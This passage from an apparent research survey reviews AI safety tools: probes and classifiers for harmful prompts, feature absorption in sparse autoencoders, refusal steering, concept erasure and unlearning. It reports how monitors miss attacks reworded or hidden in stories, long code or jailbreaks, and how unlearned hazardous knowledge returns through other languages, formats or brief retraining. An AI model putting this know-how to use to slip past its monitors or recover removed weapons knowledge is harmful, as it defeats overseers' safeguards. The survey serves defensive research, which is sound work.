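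Google's probe matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at detecting plainly worded attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and raised fewer false alarms on both kinds of harmless security prompt. This is strong evidence against the claim that probes detect only superficial patterns. But the probe missed almost five times as many of the same attacks when they were set in stories. The moving-average probe was much better at detecting attacks in stories, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, which would make it hard to use.

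The story test comes closest to replacing names with descriptions, because the underlying attack stays the same. But a story may still contain the technical terms, and it changes the length and style of the prompt. The percentages also depend on each probe's threshold. The researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a threshold that gave false alarms less weight would miss fewer attacks.

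Averaging has a different weakness, which is that harmless tokens dilute the signal in long prompts. When the researchers hid attacks in very long prompts full of code, the averaging probe missed 99 percent of them. Google's selected probe missed 3 percent, although it was trained only on short prompts.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic tested a linear probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe resisted attacks almost as well as separate language-model classifiers when each was set to refuse only 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. The probe and the classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with a classifier gave better protection than combining two classifiers.

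Google also had a language model check prompts the probe was uncertain about. The combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. A combination like this helps with a reworded prompt only if the probe is uncertain about it. The description in the three-number example scored 1 against a threshold of 3, so the system might treat it as clearly harmless and never pass it to the language model.

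None of these studies trained a probe only on the names of hazards and tested it on descriptions of the same hazards. Such a study may exist, but without one, the evidence for the fourth premise of the argument about safety tools comes from related kinds of rewording. A good experiment would pair each dangerous description with an equally detailed harmless one and keep the sentence form the same throughout. Testing every layer would also show whether names and descriptions lead to a shared representation somewhere in the model.

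### When a specific feature silences a general one

Developers might avoid choosing examples altogether by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction has a unit called a latent, which is inactive most of the time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, so that a "chemical weapon" latent, for example, could serve as a ready-made probe. Training usually minimises:

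loss = reconstruction error + *λ* × (sum of the latents' activations)

The second term rewards the autoencoder for using as little activation as possible, which can lead it to represent a general concept partly within the latent for a specific one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pig" and "mammal". Since every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can learn one latent for "pig" that also supplies the "mammal" direction, and another for "mammal, except pigs".

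Suppose that "pig" and "mammal" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Two latents, each with an activation of 1, incur a penalty of 2*λ*. One latent that points halfway between them needs an activation of √2 to produce the same sum, so its penalty is only about 1.41*λ*. Both options reconstruct the sum perfectly, so training favours the single latent.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this effect and named it feature absorption. They first trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present.

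They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One latent responded to most tokens beginning with S but not to "short", where a latent for the word itself became active instead. The "short" latent pointed only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general latent usually was, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the general latent usually did. Disabling the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but disabling it had little effect once the "starts with S" direction had been removed from it.

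Researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by others. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, but only slightly in the Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific concepts at the same time.

Absorption resembles the storage of whole expressions, because in both cases something specific replaces something more general. If a "mustard gas" latent absorbed "chemical weapon", a monitor that used only the general latent might detect obscure weapons but miss a famous one, which is the reverse of the usual worry about safety tools. Neither study tested hazards, so this is only a prediction.

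Absorption resembles the fading of "up" in frequent phrases, but it happens in the autoencoder, and the model's own hidden state keeps the general information. An ordinary linear probe still recognised that "short" begins with S, and no autoencoder latent matched such probes overall. The fading of "up" appeared in ordinary linear probes, so it reflects a change in the model's hidden states.

Absorption also requires the specific feature to imply the general one. "Mustard gas" implies "chemical weapon" but not "mustard", so absorption wouldn't explain how an opaque phrase loses the meanings of its parts. Absorption is a reason not to rely on a single latent as an alarm, but it isn't evidence that models store phrases whole.

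### Why adding a vector is easier than removing one

Adding *αv* changes every hidden state by the same amount, whether the prompt names a dangerous concept, describes it or contains nothing dangerous. A developer who adds a vector that causes refusal therefore doesn't need to detect the concept first. Removing a direction does require measuring the concept, because the amount subtracted depends on *v* · *h*. If the probe's score is too low for a description, the removal also subtracts too little.

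Adding a steering vector to every request may make the model refuse harmless ones. Developers can avoid this by adding the vector only when they detect a dangerous request, but then they depend on a detector again.

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B. These included conditional steering, which adds a refusal vector only when the hidden state meets a condition, and affine concept editing, which sets the amount of a refusal direction to the same level for every prompt.

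| Method | Ordinary harmful requests that succeed | Jailbreaks that succeed | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering | 2% | 41% | 55% |
| Affine concept editing | 3% | 9% | 7% |

Conditional steering blocked almost all plainly worded requests and left the model good at maths, but it failed on two in five jailbreaks. Affine concept editing was much harder to evade but ruined the model's maths. These results depend on how strongly each method was applied, so other settings might give a better compromise. Still, they illustrate the trade-off between a method that has to recognise a request before it acts and one that affects every request.

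### Whether refusal has one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes later work that complicates this claim. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and for refusal, just after the request. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

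Given this separation, names and descriptions could both lead to the same refusal direction late in the model, even if the model recognises them through different mechanisms. Adding the refusal vector would then cause refusal for both, but a description could still fail to activate that direction in an unmodified model.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared adding and removing refusal directions. They used 11 groups of prompts. Models decline most of these groups, for different reasons, such as hate speech, missing information or questions that treat the model as a person. They calculated a direction for each group by subtracting the average hidden state on benign prompts from the average on the group's prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly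 at right angles.

Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless prompts. Such high rates leave little room for differences, but the researchers also found a similar pattern at lower strengths. The style of refusal did vary. For example, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while others made it cite the law or say that it didn't understand.

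But removing any single direction undid at most 14 percent of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, while removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 groups undid 81 percent. In Llama 3 8B, the best single direction undid 39 percent and the mixed one undid 70 percent. The gap was smallest in Qwen 7B, where the figures were 74 and 87 percent. The mixed direction works like (1, 1, 1) in the three-number example, because averaging over several forms emphasises what they share.

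The exact percentages call for some caution. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the main safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of only 2 percent for that direction in Gemma. But the overall contrast between adding and removing appeared in all three models, which suggests that a developer needs more varied examples to remove something than to add it. Refusal is a behaviour rather than knowledge about a subject, so the same may not hold for a concept such as a weapon.

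### What remains after removing a direction

Removing even a well-chosen direction may leave information behind. In the three-number example, removing (1, 1, 1) changes the name to (0, 1, −1) and the description to (0, −1, 1). A typical harmless prompt at (0, 0, 0) lies halfway between them, so no linear probe can put both dangerous states on one side of a threshold and the harmless one on the other. But a nonlinear probe could still identify the dangerous states by their distance from zero, and so could the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear.

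*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) states that existing concept erasure methods guarantee protection only against linear probes. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) blocked particular nonlinear probes, but other nonlinear probes could still recover the concept.

Yang and colleagues argue that a concept that isn't represented linearly can't be removed from a hidden state without destroying everything else in it. Their theorem says that removing all information about such a concept must distort the hidden state at least as much as replacing the whole state with a constant. As stated, the theorem is false. If some of the numbers in a hidden state have no statistical connection with the concept, a developer can keep those and replace the others with their averages, which removes the concept and preserves useful information.

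*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* gives conditions under which a concept can be removed completely. Roughly, an autoencoder must be able to rebuild the hidden state perfectly from the concept and a remainder that is statistically independent of it. No real autoencoder is likely to meet these conditions exactly, but they show that the obstacle is practical. Part of the difficulty is that concepts overlap, as chemistry and chemical weapons presumably do. Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, point out that removing one concept can damage others that usually occur with it. Their method reduces the damage by keeping the altered hidden states within the range that natural text produces.

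### Having the model name the concept first

Yang and colleagues revised their paper in 2026 under the title *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*. Their remedy is to train a model to begin its response by listing the concepts in a request, check whether any are unsafe, and only then answer or refuse. In one example, a user asks how to avoid the police while they are looking for him, and the model writes "evading law enforcement" before it refuses.

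The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 helpful ones using LoFiT, a method that learns vectors to add to the outputs of attention heads. These vectors are the same for every prompt, so the rest of the model still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. After training on ordinary refusals, 2.5 percent of plainly worded harmful requests and 45 percent of jailbreaks succeeded. When the training responses named the concepts first, the figures were 0 and 10 percent.

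Part of this improvement could come from the model reasoning before it answers, regardless of what it writes, but two comparisons suggest that naming the concept also helps. Another method that taught the model to reason about safety reduced jailbreaks only to 17 percent. When Yang and colleagues replaced the specific concepts in the training responses with one general phrase for all unsafe requests, all six types of jailbreak succeeded more often.

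On harmless prompts from XSTest, Qwen2.5 7B refused 33 percent after training on ordinary refusals and 21 percent after training on responses that named the concepts, so the extra caution didn't come from refusing everything. The improvement over a standard commercial model is smaller than in these comparisons, because Meta's own instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B let through 18 percent of the same jailbreaks. Requests hidden in computer code still succeeded 36 percent of the time with the new method.

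If the model names the concept that a prompt describes, it can read that name as it writes the rest of its response, much as written reasoning can supply the missing step in a multi-hop question. A probe or steering vector that works on names might then work on descriptions too, if the developer applies it after the model has written the name. But the model has to recognise the concept before it can name it, and the tests used disguised requests, not descriptions of unnamed hazards.

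## Unlearning when the wording changes

Probes and steering vectors don't change a model's weights, so any information about mustard gas stays in the model. Unlearning changes the weights to remove such information. In principle, this protects better against rewording, because a model can't output information it no longer contains, however a user asks. But after unlearning, a model that fails one kind of question can often still answer another kind about the same fact.

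### Four ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it is learning. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set. If *p* is the probability of a forget-set answer, it adjusts the weights to reduce:

loss = log *p*

The logarithm has no lower limit, so the method keeps pushing just as hard after the answer has become very unlikely. It can ruin the model if the developer doesn't stop training in time.

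Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. Its loss depends on *r*, the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The formula given by Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, simplifies to:

loss = (2/*β*) × log(1 + *r*^*β*)

When *β* is 1, NPO pushes 2*r*/(1 + *r*) times as hard as gradient ascent. The two are equally strong at the start. NPO pushes about 18 percent as hard once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and about 2 percent as hard once it is a hundredth as likely.

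Refusal tuning trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with a phrase such as "I don't know". A variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), also lowers the probability of the model's original answer.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on hidden states instead of answers. Its loss, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets it out, has two terms:

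loss = ‖*h*(forget) − *c**u*‖² + *β*‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *u* is a random direction of length 1, *c* is a chosen distance along it, *h* is the hidden state at one layer, and *h*₀ is that state before unlearning. The first term pushes hidden states on hazardous text towards a single meaningless vector, which gives later layers no useful input. The second term keeps hidden states on other text where they were.

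### WMDP and keywords

Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A successful method should lower a model's WMDP score to 25 percent, the level of guessing with four options, and leave its score on general tests such as MMLU unchanged.

RMU is still one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). Recent experiments on WMDP often use small, old models. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), for example, uses two seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 and reports 54.4 percent on WMDP and 58.4 percent on MMLU before unlearning. Results on such models help to compare methods, but they don't establish how well unlearning works on today's leading systems.

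A low WMDP score may also depend on a small number of words. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) found that small random samples of the WMDP forget set were enough for effective unlearning. To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 pick out the words in each sample most relevant to a subject such as biosecurity, then ran RMU on those words alone. For Zephyr-7B, the keywords produced most of the full text's effect on the biology questions.

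Training on keywords may damage the model's representation of the concept, in which case the model should also fail when a question describes a pathogen without naming it. The damage might instead occur only when one of the keywords appears in the prompt. WMDP scores can't distinguish these possibilities if the test questions use the same vocabulary as the forget set.

If the damage depends on particular words, those words act as triggers, and a harmless question containing one should also get a damaged answer. RMU could plausibly create such triggers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that RMU pushes the hidden states of individual forget-set tokens towards the random vector. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) provide some evidence in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. They made models forget concepts such as Valentine's Day, then gave them harmless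 prompts containing words associated with the concept. Incoherent answers were concentrated among the words most specific to the concept, and RMU was one of the methods that produced this pattern. They did not test whether a hazardous question that avoids the trigger words would get a normal answer.

### Three explanations for incomplete forgetting

When a model fails one version of a question but answers another, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have a second stored form of the knowledge, or a second route to it, that the training didn't reach. It may still retrieve the fact, but training has made the particular tokens of the answer less likely. Or it may have learned to respond differently to a type of question, for example by refusing short factual questions in general. The explanations make different predictions:

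| Change in the test | Second stored form or route | Suppressed answer tokens | Response to question format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description replaces the name | Knowledge returns | Stays forgotten | Stays forgotten |
| The answer needs different tokens | Stays forgotten | Knowledge returns | Stays forgotten |
| The question has a new format but the same answer | Stays forgotten | Stays forgotten | Knowledge returns |
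| The question concerns something else in the retain set | Normal answer | Normal answer | Wrong answer or refusal |

The comparison in the table is valid only if the tests are equally hard, and often they aren't. A multiple-choice question displays the right answer, so a model with a weakened memory of it may recognise it even when it couldn't produce it unaided.

### Changing the form of the question

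Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested unlearning on 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. They asked about the same facts in pairs of formats. One format in each pair was a plain question or a fill-in-the-blank sentence, which called for the answer in its usual form. The other required the model to spell the answer character by character or choose the letter of the right option, so it had to produce tokens that the unlearning had not directly suppressed.

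The table shows how much the probability of the right answer fell for Llama 3 8B. The figures in parentheses are for people the model was supposed to remember, so a smaller fall is better.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
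| Refusal tuning | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |
| Concept redirection | 71% (3%) | 60% (8%) | 24% (3%) | 29% (2%) |

Refusal tuning taught the model to respond to the format of a question. It worked best on plain questions, which most resemble its training examples, but there it harmed answers about other people nearly as much as answers about the people the model was meant to forget. On multiple-choice questions, it had almost no effect on either group.

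Gradient ascent was more selective, but it affected plain questions almost three times as much as spelled-out answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and NPO mainly teach a model to avoid particular tokens, and that the model may still recall the fact.

After gradient ascent or NPO, Mistral 7B had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers about anyone, not just the people it was meant to forget. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the right spelled-out answer by 55 percent for those people and by 42 percent for people in the retain set. For NPO, the figures were 80 and 72 percent.

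### Redirecting a concept

Ye and colleagues propose concept redirection, which makes the model treat one person as another, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. It edits an MLP's output weights *W*, as the knowledge editing methods did for Spain's capital. The method doesn't train on answers or question formats.

The researchers run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the MLP's pattern of activity at the last token of the name. They also average the hidden states *h* for both names at the same layer, and calculate the content *v* that would turn one into the other:

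*v*(new) = *v*(King) + *h*(Trump) − *h*(King)

They then make a small change to *W* so that the pattern for King produces the new content, while patterns collected from 100,000 Wikipedia entries still produce their original content. Once they have those patterns, an edit takes about 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. The researchers asked the edited model where King's family settled when he was 11, and it answered Queens, New York, where Trump grew up.

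The edit worked best in fairly shallow layers but less well in the very first ones. This fits the evidence that a model needs a few layers to assemble a name from its tokens.

Redirection made Llama 3 forget more than the other methods did in all four formats, and it did less damage to performance on the retain set. On multiple choice, the edited model still gave the right option a probability of 54 percent, down from 71. If these questions have four options, complete forgetting would lower the probability to about 25 percent, so redirection achieved only 38 percent of the full drop.

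Its results also cast doubt on the explanation that gradient ascent only suppresses tokens. The next table shows each method's effect in the harder format divided by its effect in the matching easier format.

| Method | Multiple choice relative to fill in the blank, Llama 3 | The same, Mistral | Spelled out relative to plain question, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 41% | 7% | 34% |
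| NPO | 37% | 6% | 37% |
| Concept redirection | 41% | 42% | 40% |

Redirection never trains the model to avoid an answer's tokens, yet on Llama 3 it lost about as much of its effect in the harder formats as gradient ascent did. These formats may be less sensitive to forgetting. For example, once a model has guessed the first few letters of a spelled-out answer, the rest are easy. Token suppression better explains the results on Mistral, where gradient ascent and NPO had almost no effect on multiple choice but redirection kept 42 percent of its effect.

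These tests also don't measure whether redirection works when a question leaves out the name. The edit responds to the pattern at the end of the name "Stephen King", and the published examples all contain that name. A question about "the author of *Carrie*" might not produce the pattern, and the model would then answer as before. The method may therefore work across question formats but still depend on the name. That dependence would matter most when a question describes mustard gas without naming it.

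### Rewording the question or the answer

Rewording alone seems to matter much less than changing the type of question. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about events after its release, then applied six unlearning methods using one version of each question. They tested the model on that version and on three rewordings with the same answer. New wording rarely brought a forgotten fact back. On facts the model was supposed to forget, it scored between 3.7 points lower and 1.6 points higher on the rewordings than on the original questions.

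All three explanations are compatible with this result, because the name, the answer and the general type of question stayed the same. The result mainly rules out that the model had only learned to avoid answering one exact sentence. But the model had learned these facts recently, from a narrow set of questions. Knowledge from many documents in its original training may be harder to remove.

Scientific claims come closer to that case. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, took claims from papers in a collection used to train the OLMo models. They turned each claim into multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason questions (which ask whether one statement explains another), and divided the question types into two sets. If a claim has been removed from a model, the model should fail both sets, even if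 its developers used only one for unlearning.

The table shows some of the results after unlearning on set 1. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set.

| Model and subject | Method | Set 1 correct | Set 2 correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, computer science | Gradient difference | 94% → 58% | 89% → 88% | 59% → 56% |
| OLMo 3 7B, medicine | Gradient difference | 79% → 36% | 66% → 61% | 59% → 57% |
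| Llama 3 8B, medicine | NPO with a retain set | 72% → 27% | 56% → 15% | 65% → 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, retracted papers | NPO with a retain set | 85% → 33% | 76% → 13% | 65% → 51% |

In OLMo, most of the forgetting stayed within the set used for unlearning. In the two Llama examples, it spread to the other set, but general knowledge also fell by 14 to 18 points. This makes it hard to tell whether Llama forgot the claims or became worse at answering questions.

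Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns. Their design can't show whether those patterns are answer tokens or question formats, because both change between the sets. In one exception to the general trend, applying gradient difference to OLMo using the computer science questions in set 2 lowered the score by 6 points on set 2 but by 16 on set 1.

Yu and colleagues changed the wording of the answer and kept the question the same. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 40 unsafe requests, each paired with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They then used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn one of the compliant answers. They repeated this with all six orders of training on the three kinds of answer.

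In four of the six orders, the targeted wording became less likely but the other compliant answer did not. In the remaining two, both became less likely than the refusal. Question format can't explain the four failures, because the question never changed. Token suppression is a natural explanation, although the model might also have learned the two answers as separate responses.

The order of earlier training determined how far the forgetting spread, even when the data and algorithm were the same. A test of an unlearning method on one model may therefore be a poor guide to its effects on a model with a different training history. The experiment was small, and it tested compliance with requests rather than knowledge.

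### Why changing the MLPs may not be enough

Many unlearning methods change only the MLPs, because much research suggests that models retrieve facts there. Suslik and colleagues argue that this overlooks the token embeddings. The embeddings of "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" are likely to share a direction related to Harry Potter. If unlearning leaves them intact, every mention of these words still gives the model information about the concept, and a little further training may restore the rest of the knowledge.

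Their method, EMBER, removes this information from the embeddings in three steps. First, it collects the tokens from 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and uses matrix factorization to express each token's embedding *e* as a weighted sum of shared features *z*:

*e* = *y*₁*z*₁ + *y*₂*z*₂ + … + error

The factorization uses 100 features for Gemma 2 2B and 200 for Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, it keeps the largest 1 percent of the weights *y* and sets the rest to zero, so that each feature belongs to a small group of tokens.

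The second step identifies the features that belong to the concept. A feature passes the first test if its average weight is more than twice as large on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the neutral ones. For the second test, a language model describes what the feature's tokens have in common without seeing the concept's name. A second prompt is then used to check whether the description fits the concept. On average, fewer than three features per concept pass both tests.

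In the third step, EMBER subtracts those features from the embeddings of tokens that occurred only in the concept sentences:

*e* becomes *e* − *δ* × (sum of *y**z* over the concept's features)

If *δ* is 1, this removes exactly the part of the embedding that the factorization attributes to the concept. Suslik and colleagues usually needed a much larger *δ*. Forgetting rose steeply until *δ* reached about 50. Suppose the Harry Potter feature has a weight of 3 in "wand". Setting *δ* to 1 leaves a weight of 0, while setting it to 50 leaves 3 − 150 = −147. An edit that large does more to overwrite the token's usual meaning than to erase one part of it.

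The direction of the edit still matters. EMBER alone reduced Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts from 84 to 46 percent. Adding random noise to the same embeddings reduced it to 77 percent, and replacing each of them with the average embedding reduced it to 70 percent. EMBER changed at most 174 of Llama's tokens for any concept, about 0.14 percent of its vocabulary. In one example, Gemma could no longer identify Harry Potter but could still answer a question about Prince Harry.

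### What relearning reveals about EMBER

To test whether the knowledge was gone or only suppressed, Suslik and colleagues trained the edited models on paragraphs about each concept that did not contain the answers to the test questions. A model whose accuracy rises after this training must have kept some of the knowledge or be able to infer the answers. The table shows accuracy for Llama on this test, in which guessing would score 25 percent.

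| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% |

CRISP trains a model to suppress sparse autoencoder latents active on the forget set. SNMF is the researchers' own method for removing a concept's features from MLP weights. Before relearning, RMU looked almost perfect with or without EMBER, so its initial score was a very weak indicator of how easily the knowledge would return.

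The lowest relearned score, 35 percent, reflects two changes, because SNMF also replaces the usual way of editing the MLPs. The effect of the embeddings is clearer in the first four rows, where adding EMBER lowered relearned accuracy by 23 or 24 points. On Gemma, EMBER lowered RMU's score from 56 to 47 percent and CRISP's from 55 to 42 percent.

These results show that the embeddings matter for accessing a concept, but not that they store facts about it. Suslik and colleagues left every MLP weight unchanged when they used EMBER alone, so any facts stored in those weights were still there when accuracy fell to 46 percent. The model may have failed to recognise the words that lead to those facts. Damaged embeddings could also slow relearning, because the model has to recover the meaning of "Hogwarts" before it can learn much from a paragraph about Hogwarts.

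A good test would be to ask about the concept by describing it in ordinary words, which would avoid the edited tokens. If the model answered correctly, EMBER would have blocked the name but left the knowledge in place. The researchers did not report such a test, but they acknowledge that editing English tokens would not suppress the concept when a user asks about it in another language.

EMBER could also have trouble with hazardous names made of common words, because it edits only tokens absent from the neutral sentences. "Gas" could easily appear among 300 sentences from Wikipedia, and then its embedding would stay unchanged, even in "mustard gas". The 18 concepts included heroin and uranium, but the questions tested general knowledge of them rather than dangerous capabilities.

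### Recognising an answer and producing one

In the same study, Suslik and colleagues usually chose each method's settings by its results on multiple-choice questions, and the models then also did badly on open questions. For eight of the concepts, they instead chose settings by results on open questions. The table shows Llama's multiple-choice accuracy in both cases.

| Method | Settings chosen on multiple choice | Settings chosen on open questions |
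|---|---|---|
| SNMF | 38% | 65% |
| CRISP | 38% | 61% |
| RMU | 25% | 24% |

These methods change a model's internal features or hidden states without directly training it to avoid the answers' tokens. The simplest explanation for the one-way pattern is that a mild edit can stop a model from producing an answer while leaving it able to recognise one, whereas an edit strong enough to prevent recognition also prevents production. This is also the most likely reason that concept redirection did worse on multiple choice. At least part of what Ye and colleagues call form-dependent bias is therefore probably incomplete forgetting that only the more sensitive tests reveal.

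### Other languages and scripts

Translation changes nearly all the tokens in a question and its answer but keeps the meaning and the type of question. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictional authors, into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters, which changes the tokens without changing the language.

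TOFU compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts to be forgotten. The unlearned model passes if a statistical test gives a *p*-value above 0.1, meaning the test found no clear difference between the two. The table shows results after unlearning in English with UNLEARN, a method by the same researchers that finds and removes the directions in the weights associated with the facts.

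| Language of the test | Llama 3 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.263 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Chinese in Latin letters | not tested | 0.153 |
| Chinese in characters | not tested | 0.046 |

Both models passed when the Hindi was written in Latin letters and failed when it was written in Hindi script, although the facts were the same. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because bilingual reviewers approved slightly more of the translations in Hindi script than of those in Latin letters (Lizzo and Heck, 2026, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*). One possible reason is that an author's name is spelled nearly the same in English and romanized Hindi, so it produces similar tokens and leads to the edited knowledge in the same way.

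Most of the other methods failed the test in languages other than the one used for unlearning, but a model can fail without remembering the facts. A model that produces nonsense also fails, because it is very different from one that never learned them. After gradient ascent, for example, Llama 3's score for general usefulness fell to zero.

Lizzo and Heck also separated the directions they found with UNLEARN into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder for each language. Removing the shared part made the model forget in every language, while removing one language's remainder made it forget mainly in that language.

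This is some of the best evidence that different wordings use partly different weights. However, the results fit a single shared store of facts, with a separate way to access it for each language, better than a complete second copy. If Hindi had its own copy, removing the shared part should have left the facts available in Hindi, but it didn't.

Shao and colleagues got more mixed results in ten languages. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the expected wording it contained. The original model scored 0.77 on the facts it was supposed to forget, and a model that had never learned them scored 0.21. After unlearning with NPO, the original model's score fell to 0.08 in the language used for unlearning and to an average of 0.11 in the others.

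The average score in the other languages was below 0.21 for all six methods, so on average the models did no better there than one that had never learned the facts. The researchers still describe forgetting across languages as incomplete, because scores were usually higher in the other languages than in the language of unlearning. Part of the forgetting in the other languages was general damage. With NPO, scores on facts the model should have kept fell from 0.76 to 0.39 in those languages but stayed at 0.74 in the language of unlearning.

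Averages also hide large failures between particular languages. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the model still scored 0.52 in English, but after the same procedure in English it scored only 0.01 in Bengali. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that forgetting spreads more easily between languages that share a script or belong to the same family, and that it spreads differently in each direction because models are trained on much more text in some languages than in others.

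Both benchmarks used facts that researchers had added through further training, and Shao and colleagues taught each fact in all ten languages. That training may have created separate ways of retrieving the same fact. A model's knowledge of chemical weapons comes from its original training data, which probably contains far more English text than Bengali, so that knowledge might be shared across languages more or less than these facts were.

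A developer can reduce the gap by unlearning in several languages at once. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned in every language except one, forgetting in the remaining language improved in every case. This resembles the finding that a refusal direction calculated from many kinds of prompt removes more than a direction calculated from one kind. The result suggests that a forget set for mustard gas should include descriptions and other languages as well as the name.

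## Unlearning when the knowledge can be inferred or retrained

A forget set that covers every name, description and language for a subject may still leave a model with other facts that imply the forgotten ones. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Clara is Anna's maternal grandmother, but the model keeps two other facts: Beth is Anna's mother, and Clara is Beth's mother. If the model still answers "Clara" when someone asks for Anna's maternal grandmother, there are three possible explanations:

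- **Residue:** part of the old fact is still in the weights, and unlearning only made it harder to use.
- **A second route:** the model also learned the fact in another form, perhaps from a text about Clara's grandchildren, and unlearning missed it.
- **Derivation:** the model has lost the old fact and works out the answer from the two it kept.

Residue and a second route are failures of erasure, but derivation isn't, because a model that had never learned who Anna's grandmother is could also derive the answer. To test whether the model is deriving it, the developer could teach the model that Beth's mother is Dora. A model that derives its answer should switch to "Dora", while one that relies on the old fact should keep answering "Clara".

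Some researchers set a stricter standard. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the model could still deduce the fact. Let *K* be the facts the model knew, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, and *R* a set of rules, such as "a mother's mother is a grandmother". The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* only if:

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

Here Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. In the example, the developer would also have to remove one of the two facts about mothers. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as working backwards from a target fact to the supporting facts that a developer must remove.

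By contrast, *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", defines the target of unlearning as the forget set's influence on the model. An answer the model could derive without having seen the forget set doesn't depend on that influence.

The better definition of unlearning depends on the purpose. A researcher testing whether a method erases facts has to rule out the possibility that the model inferred the answer from other knowledge. A developer who wants the model to be unable to answer has to prevent all such inference, which for chemical weapons might mean removing a lot of ordinary chemistry.

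### Questions that depend on a forgotten fact

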